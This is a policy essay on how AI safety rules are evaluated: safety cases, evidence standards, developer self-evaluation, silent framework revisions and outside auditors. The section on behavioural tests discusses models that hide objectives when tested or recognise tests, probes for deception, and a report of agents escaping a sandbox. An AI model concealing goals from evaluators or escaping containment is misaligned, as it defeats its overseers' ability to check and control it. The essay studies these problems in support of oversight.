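A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Regulators of nuclear plants, aircraft and cars already use them. A developer might argue that a novice cannot make a weapon with its model because the model lacks some of the necessary knowledge and safeguards block the rest. Outsiders can then challenge each part, asking whether the safeguards' testers were as persistent as a terrorist would be, or whether a thief could copy the model and remove the safeguards. *Affirmative safety* proposes putting this burden of proof on developers, who would have to show that the risk is below a set threshold.

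One could evaluate a rule by giving outside critics safety cases written before and after it took effect and comparing how many serious flaws they find. This shows whether the safety cases improved, which is easier to establish than whether the world became safer.

A safety case can also become paperwork for a conclusion that everyone already believes. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Contractors had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet, but an official review found that it had missed the danger, largely because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe anyway. AI has no long record to encourage that assumption, but it also has few worked examples of safety cases. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) found very little work on safety cases for AI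 in high-hazard industries, and the two examples it cites concern hypothetical systems.

### Whether evidence should come before the rule

When evidence about catastrophes is hard to get, legislators have to decide how much to demand before they act. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in 2024 that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that such standards can delay rules until it is too late.

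Bommasani's group, with three new members, set out a fuller case in July 2025. They want evidence to be credible and useful for decisions, and they emphasise marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people could already do with tools such as a search engine. They judge the evidence to be good for some harms, such as scams and sexual images made without consent, but only partial for AI-assisted biological attacks and loss of control. A government that ignored this difference could spend its effort on the wrong problem. They also suggest strengthening defences that help with or without AI, such as ordinary cybersecurity.

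Casper and colleagues think the existing evidence is biased because companies choose what to disclose, researchers study what is easy to measure, and an unprecedented disaster leaves no data until it happens. They note that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research for decades as a way to avoid regulation. They also complain that five of the 17 authors of the 2024 article had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. The 2025 article discloses company ties and makes the same point about tobacco and fossil fuels.

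Casper and colleagues base their main proposal on a distinction between substantive and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do, for example by banning the release of certain models. Process rules govern how they do it, for example by making them register models, assess risks and report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they consider it a reason to adopt process rules immediately, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

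Bommasani's group makes similar recommendations. They want governments to encourage testing before release, require more disclosure, monitor harm afterwards and protect independent researchers from legal threats. Both groups want early rules that produce evidence. SB 53 is largely a rule of that kind, since it requires published frameworks and incident reports. But it may not produce much evidence, because California's narrow definition of an incident excluded the most informative events of 2026. Process rules therefore need evaluating too.

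Bommasani's group and Casper and colleagues disagree mainly about strict rules in the meantime and what counts as evidence for them. One of Bommasani's co-authors, Arvind Narayanan, has written with Sayash Kapoor that estimating the probability of disaster from human-level AI is "not meaningful" because there is no past data to calibrate predictions. Someone who accepts that will give little weight to expert forecasts, though there is little other evidence about some catastrophes. The two groups also disagree about thresholds based on computing power. Bommasani's group warns against relying on them entirely, while Casper and colleagues defend them for process rules, where a mistake leads to some unnecessary paperwork.

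Requiring outcome data before acting on a once-a-decade disaster would delay action by something like 60 years, so a workable standard has to accept near misses, uplift studies and forecasts as evidence. But because such disasters are rare, nobody will be able to show from outcomes that a strict rule is useless once it is in place, and it could stay in force for decades at great expense.

However, a legislator doesn't need to be 95% sure that a rule works to adopt it. If a disaster costs $1 billion, a rule that prevents 0.05 disasters a year is worth $50 million a year. If the rule has only a 50% chance of working, it is worth $25 million a year. A rule that costs $5 million a year is then worth adopting even on weak evidence, but one that costs $100 million a year isn't, even if it is certain to work. This reasoning favours starting with cheap process rules, but it would also justify expensive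 rules against a disaster that could kill millions.

Some developers have set themselves a high standard of evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Cohere's framework, which focuses on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". Cohere objects that studies of biological risk have not systematically compared AI with the internet, a fair point about marginal risk. But a company that follows this standard strictly will not prepare for a new kind of catastrophe until it can observe one.

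In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) expects that mature risk management could take decades to develop. He suggests that companies publish rough commitments early, label them as preliminary and keep improving them, as they do with their products. Critics would then judge a company less on the rigor of its first version and more on whether it resolves the open questions it has listed. This is a sensible way to begin, provided that someone checks that revisions improve the commitment rather than just make it easier to keep.

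### What tests of behaviour cannot establish

Much of the evidence that process rules produce comes from behavioural tests of models. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that these tests cannot support some of the claims that laws now rely on, such as the claim that a model has no hidden objectives. A model that conceals an objective whenever it is tested produces the same results as a model without one. Both are equally likely to pass, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a pass doesn't help the evaluator tell the two apart. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formal version of the argument.

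The argument is valid for a model that conceals perfectly, but if a model sometimes slips, the number of tests matters. If a deceptive model reveals itself in one test in 100, an honest model is about 20 times more likely to produce 300 clean tests. If it slips once in 10,000 tests, the evaluator needs about 30,000 clean tests for the same ratio. Models are getting better at recognising tests, which raises the number needed. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" where the models believe nobody is watching.

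Seth and Sankarapu are less convincing about what the laws demand. They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and frameworks but checked only four against the original text. Their claim that SB 53's risk summaries require proof of no hidden objectives is their own inference about what would make such a summary meaningful. They acknowledge that a developer can comply without that proof, and that legislators may have deliberately settled for a documented process. Even so, a developer's clean test results give an evaluator poor evidence that the law has made hidden objectives less likely.

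They also accept that behavioural tests work well for narrower claims, such as whether a model has a given ability or treats groups differently. Evaluators whom NPR interviewed, though not about this paper, took a similar view. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said results often reveal little outside the test setting, but he also saw "pretty strong evidence" that current models do not game their tasks for long-term goals. Conrad Stosz of the evaluation nonprofit Transluce considered test results among the industry's best evidence on safety.

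One reply to Seth and Sankarapu is that safety cases built on good tests can limit risk well enough, as they do for aircraft and medical devices. Seth and Sankarapu answer that physics and chemistry restrict how an aircraft or a drug can fail, while nobody knows the equivalent limits for frontier AI. Another reply is that developers can restrict and monitor a model so closely that it could do little damage even if it had hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu regard this as useful but separate, since it makes safety depend on the restrictions holding. That dependence is a real weakness, because OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox in July 2026, but an evaluator can at least test restrictions by trying to break them.

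Seth and Sankarapu would add evidence from a model's internal activity. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on this activity. It caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. At those rates, an unflagged response is at least about 20 times likelier to be honest than deceptive, if the two kinds are equally common to begin with. But the probe was trained on staged deception, and a real hidden objective might look different inside the model. Critics also say that these methods are immature and could make weak claims look scientific.

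Seth and Sankarapu call that the strongest objection to their proposal. They suggest voluntary trials in which an outside group tries to reproduce a developer's internal evidence and publishes the result, whatever it is. If the evidence can't be reproduced reliably, they think governments should ask developers to support narrower safety claims.

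## When developers evaluate the rules they wrote

In autumn 2025 OpenAI wrote, applied and evaluated a safety rule itself. It revised its Model Spec, the constitution for its models, to ask them more explicitly to respond safely to possible delusions and to watch for indirect signs of suicide risk. It wrote detailed guides to good and bad answers, used them to train ChatGPT, and then graded ChatGPT against the same guides. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on October 27, reports that the rate of answers falling short of the guides fell by 65–80%. Outsiders could not repeat the main measurement because it used customers' private conversations.

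The conflict of interest depends on the kind of rule. A safety framework restrains the company that wrote it, but the people who interpret the test results work for that company, which would lose money if they delayed a release. Outsiders can usually read the framework but can't watch the company apply it.

A constitution restrains the model, and the developer often wants the model to comply, since a chatbot that encourages suicide is a disaster for the company too. But if a chatbot sends lonely users back to their friends, those users may spend less time and money on it. Outsiders can test whether the model follows its constitution, though they can't see how it answers real users in long conversations.

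### The case for developer evaluation

The best argument for letting developers evaluate their own rules is that they have the data. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran about 36 million automated classifications on over 3 million conversations. No university has records like that. OpenAI also protected its users' privacy by using software to classify the conversations and keeping only the labels, such as whether the user seemed lonely. If the company had sent the conversations to outside researchers, strangers might have read them.

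Developers can also change the product for a study. OpenAI made one version of ChatGPT's voice warmer than usual and another more distant, which no outsider could have done.

Developers can also evaluate their own rules quickly. On September 2, 2025, OpenAI set out its safety plans for the next 120 days and said it was starting to send some conversations showing acute distress to a more careful model, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). It published results 55 days later, whereas New York's first yearly report on AI incidents is due in 2028. A developer that finds a fault can also start fixing it the same day, while an outside researcher can only report it. Karnofsky's proposal that companies publish rough commitments early and improve them depends on such quick feedback.

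### A trial of chatbots and loneliness

OpenAI's work with the MIT Media Lab, published in spring 2025, is a good test of these advantages because it combined company data with a randomised trial.

In the first part, Phang and colleagues compared heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode with a random sample of its other users. They built 25 classifiers for emotional signs in a conversation, such as the chatbot calling the user by a pet name. They also collected 4,076 survey replies from users. They examined roughly 6,000 heavy users closely, and most of them rarely or never showed most of these signs. The signs appeared regularly in the top tenth, and a few people showed them in over half of their conversations. An average over all users would have hidden this group.

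For the trial, the researchers recruited 2,539 people and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which differed in format (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and in topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). An ethics board approved the study, and the team registered its main research questions in advance. Participants answered standard questionnaires on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

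The full results are in Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. People who used the chatbot more ended up lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting scores. The link was modest. The correlation between time spent and change in social contact was −0.217, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change.

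Nobody assigned people to heavy or light use, so this link does not show that heavy use caused the loneliness. Someone whose relationship ended in week two might have become lonelier and used the chatbot more as a result.

The comparison between voice and text did use random assignment, but the analysis lost part of the benefit of randomization by adjusting for time spent. With that adjustment, Fang and colleagues found that people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text. But the engaging voice also led people to talk for longer, 6.16 minutes a day against 4.35 for text. If extra time is harmful, adjusting for it removes that harm from the estimate of the voice's effect. Only 981 of the 2,539 recruits finished, which could also distort the comparison if different kinds of people dropped out of different groups.

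The biggest gap is that everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it could show which version of ChatGPT was better for people but not whether they would have been better off without it. On average, participants were less lonely after four weeks, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain this. Adding a tenth group of average size that didn't use a chatbot would have cost about $11,000 in payments to participants. Phang and colleagues list such a group among the things they would add next time.

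Even so, this is fairly credible work. Seven of the trial's eleven authors were at MIT, the paper lists the other four as OpenAI staff, and the team published findings that were awkward for the company. The usage analysis is harder to trust. The team released the instructions for its classifiers, so others can try them on other conversations. But to protect users, the team didn't store the contents of the ChatGPT conversations, so nobody can check whether the classifiers labelled them correctly.

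### The October 2025 figures

The OpenAI post of October 2025 covered three kinds of risk and measured ChatGPT's answers in three ways.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Estimated fall in substandard answers, real use | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Fall in undesired answers, rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
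| Acceptable answers on an automated test, before and after | 27%, 92% | 77%, 91% | 50%, 97% |

Of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

The counts have the same weakness as surveys of rare harms. If OpenAI's software wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 2,000, the count would include about 400,000 false cases, a third of the 1.2 million. The software also misses real cases. OpenAI explains this problem in a footnote and warns that its estimates may change materially.

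The improvement looks real, since all three methods show one, but its size depends on the method. On the automated test for psychosis and mania, the failure rate fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%. The clinicians found a drop of 39%. They compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, while the automated test compared it with the previous version of GPT-5, so the two figures should not match exactly. But OpenAI also trained the model with the guides that its automated test used for grading, and a model can learn to satisfy a guide without becoming equally helpful. The clinicians' ratings are a better check on this, although OpenAI recruited the clinicians. They agreed with one another on 71–77% of ratings, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses.

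OpenAI reports how much the rate of substandard answers fell in real use, but not the starting rate. A 65% fall could be from 20% of sensitive conversations to 7%, or from 1% to 0.35%. These two cases would have very different consequences for 1.2 million people a week.

These figures measure compliance with the rules, not what happened to users after the conversation. If bad answers contribute to 10% of self-harm among these users, cutting bad answers by 65% would prevent 6.5% of it. If they contribute to only 1%, the same cut would prevent 0.65%. OpenAI has published nothing that would help estimate the actual share.

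Finding out would mean following people, with their consent, after they talk to the chatbot, or comparing hospital records between places that got the new model at different times. Phang and colleagues argued that a company should not experiment on users' emotional wellbeing without asking them first. That is right, but it does not rule out a study with volunteers or a staggered launch the company would have done anyway.

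OpenAI also had to decide what a good answer is, with help from over 170 clinicians. They had a lot of professional knowledge to draw on about suicide, but less about emotional reliance. OpenAI's guide separates healthy engagement from attachment that comes at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. An isolated widower who talks to ChatGPT every evening might draw that line elsewhere, and so might his children. The public had no formal say in where OpenAI drew it, and Kolt and colleagues criticise constitutions that companies write for themselves partly for this lack of public input.

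### What sponsorship does to research

OpenAI's figures may be accurate but could still mislead if the company chose which questions to ask and which answers to publish. A developer that runs ten studies and publishes only the two that went well can give a false overall impression, even if both are correct. Outsiders can't tell how often this happens in AI because they don't know how many studies exist. The problem of sponsored research is better documented in medicine.

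A 2012 review by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, combined studies comparing company-funded trials with others. It found that company-funded studies were 1.32 times as likely to report a positive outcome, according to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*. If 50 of 100 independent trials favoured a treatment, about 66 of 100 company-funded ones would. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that a 2017 update, covering 75 studies that compared over 8,000 trials, had similar results.

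The company-funded trials did not score worse on standard measures of the risk of bias. One possible explanation was that their conclusions went further than their data. A company can also get a good result honestly by choosing an easy question, such as whether its drug beats a placebo when doctors want to know whether it beats the rival drug. An outsider who checked only the methods would find nothing wrong. Similarly, the chatbot trial's methods were sound for comparing versions of ChatGPT, but it had no group that went without ChatGPT.

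Of eleven studies of surgical research, five found a significant association between industry funding and positive results, and six did not. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that, among trials with industry funding, results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those that industry funded alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. Part of that gap could arise because companies may choose to fund trials of the treatments most likely to work. This would be easier to check if researchers shared their data, but only 5 of the 409 trials are listed as having simply made it available to others.

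Social media is a closer comparison because its companies also hold the data. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for authors who had recently worked for, worked with or taken money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. They found such ties for 49% of the papers, but a reader could have identified them from the paper itself in only 20%. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. Papers with ties got about twice as much attention from both scientists and the public as papers without them.

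The ties were unusually common in research on why people share false news and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. That pattern would suit the companies because it draws attention to users' choices rather than product design, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't show that industry money caused it. They also define a tie broadly. An academic who once wrote a paper with a Microsoft researcher counts, even if the new paper is about Twitter. The evidence of poor disclosure is stronger than the evidence of bias.

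Developers sometimes ask awkward questions about their own rules. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), who all work at Google DeepMind, studied whether AI assistants that faithfully follow their users' values could stop those values from changing. In their mathematical model, an assistant learns a person's past values and then pulls the person back towards them, so a whole society can be slow to adapt when conditions change. They conclude that fixed forms of alignment carry this risk. Although Google has plenty of data on real users, the study uses none and relies on equations and simulations.

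### Rating safety frameworks from outside

Outsiders can assess a developer's safety framework without the developer's data. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Lily Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept. Two researchers split the scoring, which ran from 0% for no mention to 100% for exemplary treatment, and two others reviewed every score.

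Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that copied the best existing treatment of each criterion would have scored 54%, which suggests that known methods could have made up much of the shortfall. Companies lost points for frequently using phrases such as "may consider", because nobody can show that a company has broken a promise to consider something.

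These scores, like those for the White House commitments, reflect what companies published, which may differ from what they do. xAI got credit for promising to share test results even though it released its Grok 4 model without the usual report. Other raters reach different results. AI Lab Watch, which looks at companies' wider conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead. Outside raters can also have conflicts of interest. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The study discloses this and gives reasons for every score, so readers can check whether G42's was generous.

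A rating also goes out of date when the company rewrites the document. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

### What changelogs leave out

In *Silent Revision* (September 2026), Zhu examined those rewrites. Zhu collected every public version of the same twelve developers' frameworks, along with whatever each developer had published about its changes. Seven developers had issued more than one version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them.

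The coding had three steps.

1. Find each commitment in the old version and its counterpart in the new one. Record whether the developer kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. Then list any new commitments.
2. Decide whether the change is material, meaning that it affects the commitment's scope, its threshold, who must act, how binding it is, what the company will disclose or what follows from a test result.
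3. For each material change, read only the developer's own account of the revision. The change counts as announced if a reader would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partially announced if the account mentions only the general subject, and silent if it does not mention even that.

Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account. They contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 partially announced. The strict test counts both groups as unidentified:

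strict rate = (118 + 134) ÷ 392 = 64%,

lenient rate = 118 ÷ 392 = 30%.

| Revision | Developer's account | Material changes | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | Changelog | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Announcement | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | Changelog | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Announcement | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | Changelog | 27 | 48% | 11% |
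| Meta 1.1 to 2 | Changelog | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 2025 to 2026 | Changelog | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Announcement | 24 | 71% | 25% |

The other four revisions were all by xAI, which published no account of any of them.

Some of the changes mattered. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In the next version, it removed the number and replaced the dates with "historical rates", while its announcement described sharpening the definitions. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models. It made this optional in the next version and did not list the change among the twelve items in its changelog. By contrast, Meta stated plainly in its changelog that it had changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

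Meta had also replaced an earlier version of its framework without changing the version number. The replacement no longer covered models that merely matched the most advanced ones. A reader could find that change only by comparing saved copies.

Anthropic is the only developer that publishes marked-up versions showing every edit. It has done so for five of the eight revisions Zhu lists (the paper's text gives seven). Zhu treats these five as fully disclosed and leaves them out of the 64%. As a check, Zhu traced one of them and found five material changes. The mark-up showed all five, but Anthropic's written summaries did not identify two of them. Anthropic did not publish a mark-up for its largest revision, from 2.2 to 3.0. It explained at length why it was dropping its promise to pause on its own, but did not mention that it had also dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that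 might need stronger safeguards.

### How far to trust the count

Zhu held the hypothesis, wrote the coding rules and made the final decisions. Anthropic's Claude did the first round of coding. To test reliability, Zhu had it code all 710 commitments three more times, then gave the 249 disputed ones to fresh copies without access to the earlier answers. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50. No other person coded anything independently.

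The models' labels closely matched Zhu's on which changes were material. On the sample, they matched much less well on whether developers had announced those changes, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partially announced. These disagreements affected the strict rate only slightly, since the two models' rates on the sample were 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%.

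The strict rate deserves more weight than the lenient one because it changed less when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases. It fell from 67% to 64%, while the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. However, in about half of the changes counted in the strict rate, the developer did mention the general subject.

Because every coder was a Claude model, their agreement may partly reflect shared tendencies. Anthropic made Claude and is also one of the companies studied. Anthropic's two revisions do not have the lowest strict rates, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism, but human coders would provide a better check.

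Zhu's other main finding is that 75% of traced changes, 230 of 306, weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. This excludes 173 new commitments. With those included, the share is about 48% of all material changes. The coding rules also count a change as weakening if it strengthens a commitment in one way and weakens it in another. Without those mixed cases, the 75% figure falls to 70%. These results support the conclusion that developers mostly loosened their existing commitments, but not that three quarters of all their changes weakened the frameworks. Loosening a commitment also doesn't necessarily reduce safety, since the old one may have set a pointless test.

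Developers failed to fully identify 70% of the weakened commitments and 52% of the strengthened ones. The gap is in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions, which would happen by chance about 4% of the time. On the lenient test, the gap nearly disappears, at 33% and 30%. Companies seem to mention the subject of a commitment about as often whether they weakened or strengthened it, but are less likely to state the direction of the change when they weakened it. Zhu does not infer that they meant to hide anything. Changelog writers may describe the themes they had in mind and overlook individual sentences.

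The study also gives no sign that SB 53 encourages vaguer frameworks. The share of weakening was 78% in revisions before the law took effect and 72% in those after. The study doesn't show that disclosure improved, either. The strict rate was 60% in the three earlier revisions with an account and 67% in the five later ones, but these are too few revisions to show an effect in either direction.

### What a developer can credibly do

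A developer can credibly look for faults in its own model and test whether a fix works. It has the data and the tools, and a false report of success would leave it with a faulty product. It can also count how often something happens, if it fixes the definition in advance and publishes the starting rate along with the percentage change. OpenAI warns that later figures may not be comparable because its methods will change. Statistical agencies have the same problem when they update the basket of goods behind a price index, so they calculate the old and new versions side by side for a while. A developer could likewise run its old and new classifiers side by side.

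A developer's studies of social effects deserve more trust when it publicly registers the research question, shares control of the study with outside researchers and commits to publishing the results whatever they are. Results that are unwelcome to the developer are also easier to believe, because sponsorship bias is unlikely to explain them. One example is a paper OpenAI co-authored that linked heavy use of ChatGPT to loneliness. If the same team had found no link, readers would have had more reason to question its choice of measures.

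A developer is a poor judge of whether its framework was strict enough, because strict rules burden the developer while other people bear much of the risk of lax ones. It should not be the only one to describe its revisions, and it can easily publish a copy with every change marked so that others can describe them too. It also can't establish from its records that a rule has made people safer. Those records stop when a conversation ends, so the developer can't tell from them whether someone deleted the app in despair or because they no longer needed it.

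## Choosing, paying and giving access to an outside evaluator

An outside evaluator is a person or body that assesses compliance or effects and isn't employed by the rule-maker. Being outside the company doesn't make an evaluator independent of it. If a developer chooses and pays the evaluator and can cut the report, readers have little more reason to trust the result than if the developer had written it.

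### Six choices behind the word "independent"

Anyone setting up an evaluation has to decide who selects the evaluator, who pays, what the evaluator may see, who sets the question, who can delay or redact the report, and who may talk to the evaluator. An arrangement can do well on some of these and badly on others. For example, a university team with its own grant can publish what it likes about a chatbot, but if the company holds all the data, the team may have no findings to publish.

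| | Government body | University | Nonprofit | Commercial auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects it | Law or ministers | The researchers themselves, or a company offering data | For inside work, usually the company | Usually the company |
| Who pays | Taxpayers or a levy | Grants, some from industry | Donors | The company |
| What it may see | What the law lets it demand | Public data, or what a company shares | What the agreement allows | What the contract or an audit law allows |
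| Who sets the question | Legislature or agency | The researchers, within the data they can get | Both sides negotiate | The client or an audit standard |
| Who can hold back the report | Ministers, secrecy laws | A company that supplied data on that condition | A company with redaction rights | Often the client |
| Who may talk to it | Witnesses it can summon | Volunteers | Staff the company approves | Staff the company provides |

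The table describes tendencies, and government bodies in particular often have less power than it suggests. When the US AI Safety Institute arranged in August 2024 to test new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, its access depended on agreements with the two companies, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. An agency that enforces a rule may also want the rule to look successful.

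Commercial auditors have the staff and procedures for large jobs, but a client who dislikes the result can hire a different auditor the next year. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) notes that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

Evaluators have started to write down what they need. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) mentions a set of minimum conditions that covers access to models, pay that depends on the result, and when an evaluator should step aside.

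### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should select and pay an auditor comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996 the state had required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit by a private firm, which each plant chose and paid. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that tested a different system. The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system for two years, while the rest kept the old one.

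The new system changed four things.

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer shop for a lenient one.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to pay for a proper audit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges revisited a random sample of the plants and repeated the auditors' measurements. Auditors knew that this would happen but not where.
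4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

Under the old system, the audits missed most violations. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in their chimney smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. So at least 52 of every 59 plants over the limit were reported as within it. The false readings clustered just below the limit, low enough to pass but not so low that they looked suspicious.

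Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some auditors worked under both the old and new systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully on the plants that hadn't chosen them. The improvement therefore probably didn't come from the new system attracting more honest people.

The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the cut came from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as closing a plant, for extreme violations, so honest reports mattered most to those plants.

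The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't separate the effect of random assignment from the effects of better pay and repeat measurements. It also measured emissions but not the health of people living nearby. Still, few studies of auditing have traced how auditors' incentives affect both their reports and what firms do next. Gujarat later adopted random assignment for its environmental audits.

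### What carries over to AI

Random assignment would work poorly for AI because it needs many auditors who can do the same job, and AI evaluators specialise. SecureBio, a nonprofit, studies biological risks, while Apollo Research studies whether models scheme against their developers, so a lottery that swapped them would make both worse at their work. An AI evaluator who angers OpenAI also loses one of perhaps five companies whose models matter most, whereas an auditor in Gujarat who angered one plant had hundreds of others to work for.

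Payment from a central pool carries over more easily, since it doesn't depend on numbers. Repeat measurement may carry over best of all. Suppose a second evaluator rechecks a random 20% of the first one's findings. If five findings are false, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67,

and with ten false findings it is 0.89. An evaluator who expects this check has a good reason to be careful even if the company chose and paid both of them, though they would need to be strangers to each other's business.

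Rechecking works only where there is a right answer to compare with. A second evaluator can count the same incidents in the same logs or confirm that a developer ran the tests it promised. A judgement about how dangerous a model will be next year is much harder to recheck, and paying evaluators for "accuracy" on such questions would mostly reward them for agreeing with each other.

Gujarat's plants also had a regulator who could close them. If nobody acts on an AI evaluation, honest reports may change very little.

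### Anthropic's terms

In September 2026, after the summer's break-ins, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the same access as employees. People now call them "embedded evaluators". A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had started work.

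Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They aren't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto what they publish about risks, incidents and its practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these redactions in public without revealing what was removed.

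Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. METR is in the top tier, and other evaluators get less access. Those in the middle tier can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Those in the lowest tier see less, investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier, so Anthropic could block publication of its findings on one of the gravest risks.

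METR takes no payment for this kind of work. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR is funded by donations but accepts free access and tokens (units of model use) from the companies. This makes METR mildly dependent on the companies, since it would lose some of the material it works with if Anthropic withdrew access.

The commercial arrangement is weaker. Anthropic is also paying Accenture, a consulting firm, to evaluate its models. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic expects each company to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building this capacity. Accenture makes money by helping businesses use AI, and had announced in 2025 that it would train about 30,000 of its staff on Claude, so a harsh report on Claude could hurt Accenture's own sales. Anthropic seems aware of the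 problem. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), it acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better.

METR's earlier study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows what redaction does in practice. It examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and concluded that the company's public risk report understated the acceleration. Anthropic didn't stop METR from publishing this finding, though it was awkward for a company preparing to sell shares while its chief executive called for a slowdown.

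Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the danger (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement). His argument is reasonable for this subject, but a company that wanted to hide something would make the same one. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can at least see where they have to trust METR.

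### OpenAI's terms

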